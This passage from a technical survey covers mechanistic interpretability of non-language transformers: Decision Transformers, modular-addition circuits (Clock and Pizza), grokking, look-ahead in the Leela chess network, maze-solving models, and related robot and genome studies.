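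In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built a similar matching rule into a transformer based on the Decision Transformer. They trained it on the learning histories of other agents so that it could adapt to a new goal without changing its weights. They tried matching states alone and states together with the preceding action and reward. In a task with a hidden key and door, their model needed up to 27 times less data than the standard method. In a simpler task with a hidden goal, good training settings took about 20 attempts to find, compared with more than 400 for the standard model. These gains show that matching is useful when the goal differs between inputs but stays fixed within each one, though not that an ordinary Decision Transformer learns to do it.

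A transformer can also find a matching state without copying the old action. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes, using a record of earlier exploration. That exploration was mostly random, so repeating a recorded action would often be wrong. In branching mazes, the model still chose correctly when its last layer could attend only to records that contained the current state.

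Fang and Rajan found that earlier layers had added information to each record. From this information, they could decode whether the record lay on the path from the start of the maze to the reward, and which action would reverse the recorded move. When they restricted attention to records off that path, the model did worse. The last layer therefore looks up the current state as an induction head would, but retrieves the result of a computation rather than a past action. A search for induction heads in a Decision Transformer should test what the head copies as well as where it attends.

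### Whether Decision Transformers need attention

MemoryDT has to retrieve an earlier observation, which many Decision Transformer benchmarks don't require. In a Markov task, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the best action doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Several groups have questioned whether attention, or any use of history, helps in these tasks.

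Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?*, replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence in order and updates a running memory. They compared both with imitation from the current state on tasks where the agent has to balance a pendulum or swing it upright. After training on expert recordings, the average returns were:

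| Task | Recordings | Decision Transformer | LSTM | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a simple pendulum | 1,000 | 455 | 985 | 62 |
| Balance a rotary pendulum | 5.95 | 0.46 | 5.93 | 1.82 |
| Swing up a rotary pendulum | 2.93 | 0.74 | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Balance a real rotary pendulum | 5.95 | 0.38 | 5.98 | 5.96 |

The LSTM also uses history, so these results are evidence against attention rather than memory. On the real pendulum, imitation did just as well without history. Siebenborn and colleagues used the default settings of the original Decision Transformer code, so tuning might have narrowed the difference. They also found that changing the requested RTG had no visible effect on the return of either sequence model, contrary to what Chen and colleagues found.

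In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a Decision Transformer trained on a simulated hopping robot spread its attention over all 20 steps of its context. When they replaced this attention with a learned table of weights that was the same for every input, nearly all the weight fell on recent tokens and performance improved. They also cite Lawson and Qureshi, who replaced the attention parameters learned in one robot environment with those learned in another and saw almost no loss of performance. In models like these, researchers may learn little from an attention pattern about how the model chooses its actions.

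Kim and colleagues then replaced attention with convolution, which combines nearby tokens using fixed learned weights. Each filter covered only the current and previous time steps. The average score rose from 76.4 to 82.2 on locomotion tasks and from 62.2 to 86.2 on eight Atari games. A hybrid with attention in its last layer had the highest Atari average, 94.7. Most of its lead over the purely convolutional model came from Breakout, where it scored 416.0 compared with 352.7. The Decision Transformer did worse with a shorter context, so the advantage of convolution doesn't come only from ignoring distant steps.

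They also set parts of the input to zero in the hopping task. Removing the RTG or the earlier states reduced the convolutional model's performance by more than 40 per cent, while removing the actions had no effect. The Decision Transformer's performance fell only slightly in each case. Its weak response to the RTG resembles the result of Siebenborn and colleagues and suggests that some Decision Transformers would be poor subjects for studying how a target changes behaviour.

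Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, removed the history as well as the attention. They kept the best tenth of the recordings and trained an MLP to imitate them from only the current state. On locomotion data with a single reward at the end of each episode, the MLP beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine datasets and averaged 78.2 to its 75.4. It had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. The difference between the averages is small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no evidence here that the larger model justified its extra parameters and training time.

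The MLP also scored slightly higher in a robot-arm comparison, with a success rate of 0.89 against the Decision Transformer's 0.86. But that Decision Transformer had a context of only one time step, so the result can't show whether history helps. Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward comes at the end, giving the model the RTG has much the same effect as discarding the bad recordings. They assume that the current state, perhaps with a few recent steps, contains what the agent needs.

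The memory task violates this assumption if the model receives only the current view. How much history the model needs depends on the agent's route. On the direct route, the instruction is always four steps, or 12 tokens, before the decision. Three layers of Kim and colleagues' filters can reach 15 tokens back, so in principle a convolutional model could also solve the task on this route. If the agent takes several extra steps before the decision, the instruction is too far back for the filters to reach. An attention head could still find it by its content, as long as it remains in the context.

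MemoryDT's context covers nine steps, so a longer delay would push the instruction out of it too, and the agent would have to look back. *Decision Titan* (2026) addresses this limit by combining the Decision Transformer with Titans, an architecture that adds a long-term memory. The model could then use an instruction that was no longer in the sequence, and a researcher tracing that instruction would have to examine the memory as well as the attention heads.

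## The same methods on sums, chess, mazes, robots and genomes (2023 to 2026)

The MemoryDT studies found what the model remembers, but not the steps that turn this memory into an action. Researchers have traced such steps more fully in other transformers that don't process ordinary text. The most complete explanation is of a one-layer model that adds two numbers.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The input is "a b =", and the model predicts the answer at the last token. It has one layer, four heads, a residual stream of 128 numbers, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation, so it is about as simple as the Decision Transformer Bloom analysed in the obstacle room.

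The model places each number on a circle. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these values with the ones for $b$ to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. If $\alpha$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, they use two trigonometric identities:

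$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos(w_k c) + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin(w_k c)$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. This step needs only a matrix, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each answer.

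Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, which is 2. With $k = 1$, each number is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum. That point is at 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. With $k = 2$, each number is a turn of 144 degrees and the same steps apply. The scores are:

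| Answer | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Each frequency gives fairly high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out. This matters more with 113 possible answers, because a single frequency would score the closest wrong answer at 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct one.

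Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm using the framework of embeddings, heads and OV circuits from Elhage and colleagues, but they analysed the weights as waves rather than token by token. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves, and found that the embeddings used only six of 56 possible frequencies. Later steps made significant use of five of these. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted function of $a+b$ explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output.

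The interventions supported the explanation unusually well. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the logits that the algorithm predicts, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other components had been slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

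Even here, about 15 per cent of the MLP neurons were not well described by a simple function of one frequency. The task is also ideal for this kind of analysis, because it has an exact rule and only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test every one.

### Progress before the sudden change

Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Like the sudden appearance of induction heads, it could suggest that the mechanism forms all at once.

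Knowing the final algorithm allowed researchers to measure progress during training. The restricted loss keeps only the five important frequencies in the logits, to test how well the algorithm works without memorised answers. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the loss on the training data. It should stay low while the model relies on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, and rise as the model starts to use the algorithm.

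| Passes through the data | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss falls suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

The algorithm therefore formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. In the last phase, weight decay removed the memorised solution, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the models did not generalise.

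Bloom had a similar reason for training his obstacle-room model long after its loss had levelled off. In the addition model, extra training replaced memorisation with a general solution, but that model learned from a small sample of a task with an exact rule. With enough data, it generalised without the delay.

A researcher can calculate these measures only after working out which frequencies the finished model uses. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the sudden change would happen.

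### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a similar network can learn a different algorithm for the same task. They trained two one-layer models to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. The other had the same attention weights for every input, which makes it harder to multiply two inputs, and it learned an algorithm they call the Pizza.

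Both models put the numbers on circles, so the embeddings alone would not have revealed the difference. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{bmatrix}\cos(w_k(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w_k(a+b)/2)\end{bmatrix}$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends on the sum. How far it is from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. To identify the line, the MLP needs an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting score for answer $c$ is

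$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The Clock's score has only the second factor. On a 12-hour clock face with $k = 1$, the first factor is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are on opposite sides and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a Pizza algorithm with one circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although their answers differ.

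Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the algorithm. The logit of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs in the model with constant attention, but not in the ordinary model. When they kept only one circle of embeddings in the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

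"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared how the logits responded to small changes in each input's embedding. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so changing either one in the same way should have the same effect. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.99 in the constant-attention model and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

The Pizza model made up for its weakness with several circles of different frequencies. It answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Clock model, with three circles, answered every sum correctly. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, models switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Some models learned several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm, and others learned more complicated methods that did not use circles.

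*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm. In a model that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds strongly to about every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.9, so it gives a rough remainder after division by four. Groups of neurons with other frequencies give other rough remainders, which together identify the answer. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders.

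*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a very different network, a diffusion model that generates an image of the answer from images of the numbers. This model also represented the numbers as waves and combined them using the trigonometric identities for addition.

These results support universality only at some levels of description. Two Decision Transformers might represent an obstacle with the same direction but combine it with the RTG in different ways, so finding the same feature in both wouldn't show that they share a circuit.

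### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Without the search, the network proposes a move after a single pass through its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated whether the network considers later moves during that pass.

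The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 heads per layer and 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares and no causal mask, since the whole board is available from the start. A researcher can therefore patch a single square, whereas a Decision Transformer usually encodes an entire scene in one state token. The logit of a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

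Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. They created corrupted inputs for patching by choosing small changes, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker model's output. Both choices favour positions where simple rules are not enough.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela works out this sequence before choosing the knight move, information at h4 should affect its choice.

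The patching results matched this prediction across the dataset. Replacing the layer-10 activation at the third move's landing square with the corrupted version lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. As a control, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55.

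Head L12H12, in layer 12, often attended from the first move's landing square to the third's, which would carry information about the third move to where it is needed. Jenner and colleagues set this one attention weight to zero and left about 1.5 million others unchanged. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights had much less effect.

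They also found 78 heads whose attention followed the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. Blocking this information lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles with a longer solution. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

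Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations and the first move's landing square. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

Reading the circuit from the weights would have been harder. Leela's attention scores include a term from an extra network that processes the whole board, so the query and key matrices don't fully determine where a head attends. Leela also normalises the residual stream itself, while most modern transformers normalise only the input to each layer. Jenner and colleagues mostly avoided these problems by intervening on activations and attention weights, but they did not work out the full algorithm.

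### How far ahead, and along how many lines

The selected puzzles overrepresent sacrifices. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker when the two squares differed.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In three-move puzzles, head L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves shared a square and the third went elsewhere. When all three landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. L12H12 was also more important in puzzles ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in longer puzzles without checkmate. Averaging over all puzzles would hide these differences.

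Patching the landing square of the fifth move also affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The probe's accuracy was low for the seventh move but still above that of a probe on a random network. The same heads seemed to respond to similar patterns of squares at different points in a sequence, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each distance.

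Jenner and colleagues had tested only one sequence of moves per puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz selected 609 positions in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Corrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often increased the probability of the first move in the other line, so Leela seems to use information about both.

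Cruz concludes that these tests can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned many common sequences might also store the expected next moves at their squares and use them to choose the first move. The interventions show that information about future moves affects the choice, but not how the network arrived at those moves.

### Correct moves that the last layers reject

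A network can also calculate the right move but choose another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela would choose after each layer. Because Leela normalises its residual stream, they removed the later layers' outputs but kept those layers' normalisation steps.

In many puzzles, a middle layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Repeating the earlier patching, ablation and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles gave the same pattern of results, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe was up to 79 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. This replicates the evidence for look-ahead and shows that look-ahead can operate even when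 the network chooses the wrong move.

Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues proposed that the late layers bias the network towards safe play. To test this, they added a direction to the residual stream after layer 13 that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, well above the result for random directions.

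This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but besides restoring lost answers, the intervention let the network solve 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Many puzzles reward sacrifices, so weakening that preference would help on them even if the network had never calculated the solution. The late layers also generally improve play. In a tournament between layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier had 1,670.

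Leela learns to imitate the results of its own search, so it might have been trained to make these errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it preferred the correct move in 99.4 per cent of them, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The researchers suggest that the network learned a preference that suits ordinary games and applied it to positions where it does not work.

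A correct action in a middle layer of a Decision Transformer might have a simpler explanation. When MemoryDT is given an RTG of 0, it has to identify the matching object to go to the other one. A probe could therefore find the successful choice even though the model is conditioned to fail.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of Leela's calculations in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replaced both its MLPs and its attention modules with sparse substitutes. In a case study, they traced pathways that corresponded to tactical considerations and tested them with interventions. They also report that Leela processes several lines of reasoning in parallel, which is consistent with Cruz's results on alternative moves.

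### Mazes written as text

Maze-solving is closer to the gridworlds used for Decision Transformers. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained a language-model architecture on mazes, each written as a list of connected cells in random order, followed by the start, the target and the shortest path. The model learned to predict the path one cell at a time. Like a Decision Transformer, it learned from recorded solutions, but it was not given a return-to-go.

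The maze study used a model with about 1.2 million parameters, trained on mazes without forks, and one with about 9.6 million, trained on mazes with forks. The larger model produced exactly the right path in 82.4 per cent of new six-by-six mazes. On mazes with forks, the smaller model reached the target 94.5 per cent of the time, but only 37.5 per cent of its paths avoided going through walls, a failure that a test of the endpoint alone would have missed.

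Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution to help find heads involved in following a path. With dozens of possible cells, there was no obvious pair of outputs to compare, so they compared the correct token with the average of all the others. In the smaller model, one of the heads they examined attended mostly to cells directly connected to the current one, and not to neighbours behind a wall.

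In the larger model, linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the residual stream at one token, the marker just before the path begins, and worked best at layer 2. The smaller model did not develop such a clear linear representation. These results were correlational, because the study did not test whether changing the representation would change the model's path.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) added that test. They trained two six-layer models. The one with learned position embeddings solved 96.6 per cent of mazes, and the one with rotary attention solved 94.3 per cent.

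In the input to both models, each connection ends with a semicolon. Some first-layer heads attended from the semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, which name the two connected cells. They copied information about both cells to the semicolon, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit.

Spies and colleagues checked this explanation by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer. The rotary model had one feature for each connection. The other model represented each connection with two features, a general one for semicolons and one specific to the connection. In that model, the specific features closely matched what the heads' OV circuits wrote, once they accounted for the general feature. Replacing a head's output with its average from mazes without the connection also changed the expected features. Two methods with different assumptions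 therefore identified the same representation.

Spies and colleagues turned on a connection's feature at every semicolon to add that connection to the maze, and set the feature to zero to remove it. They counted an intervention as successful if the model then produced the right path for the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them, which they interpret as a sign that the models rely more on a connection's presence than on its absence.

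That interpretation is based mainly on the rotary model. In the model with learned positions, every removal failed, but for an unrelated reason. The test required an input with one more connection than the model had received in training, and the model could not handle the extra length. Adding a connection through its feature, without lengthening the input, still worked in 35 per cent of cases, so the limit came at least partly from input length rather than the number of connections.

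The difference might also arise because zeroing a feature leaves the original cell tokens in the input. Later heads might recover the connection from those tokens, much as backup heads can replace an ablated head. In a Decision Transformer, removing an object's feature from one state token could fail in the same way if the object also appears in other states.

### Robots and genomes

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that produce movements from camera images and written instructions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon and colleagues compared directions in the MLPs of these models with word embeddings, an idea related to the logit lens, and found directions associated with concepts such as speed. Activating these directions changed how the robot moved, in simulation and on a physical arm, without further training. This tests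 the directions causally but doesn't explain how the model normally combines them to choose an action.

Brixi and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Evo 2, a model trained to predict genome sequences. They found features that matched known biological structures, including the boundaries of exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep in the final RNA. Evo 2 combines attention with convolution, so the method doesn't depend on a standard transformer. A match with known structures is weaker evidence than the interventions of Spies and colleagues because it shows only what a feature responds to.

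### Software for Decision Transformers

*DT-Circuits*, software by the GitHub user sadhumitha-s, combines several of these methods for Decision Transformers. It is intended to measure how much the state, action and RTG tokens contribute to each action's logit, find the smallest set of components needed for a behaviour, and split activations into sparse features. It uses the TransformerLens framework and has an interactive demonstration called DT-Explorer.

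The documentation for Joseph Bloom's earlier toolkit listed causal scrubbing of proposed circuits as future work. DT-Circuits makes causal testing one of its main purposes, but its stated objectives are not evidence that any particular model contains a circuit.

An automated search would also have to handle repeated RTG tokens like those in MemoryDT. If it corrupts the connections from one of these tokens at a time, it could discard connections that matter as a group.
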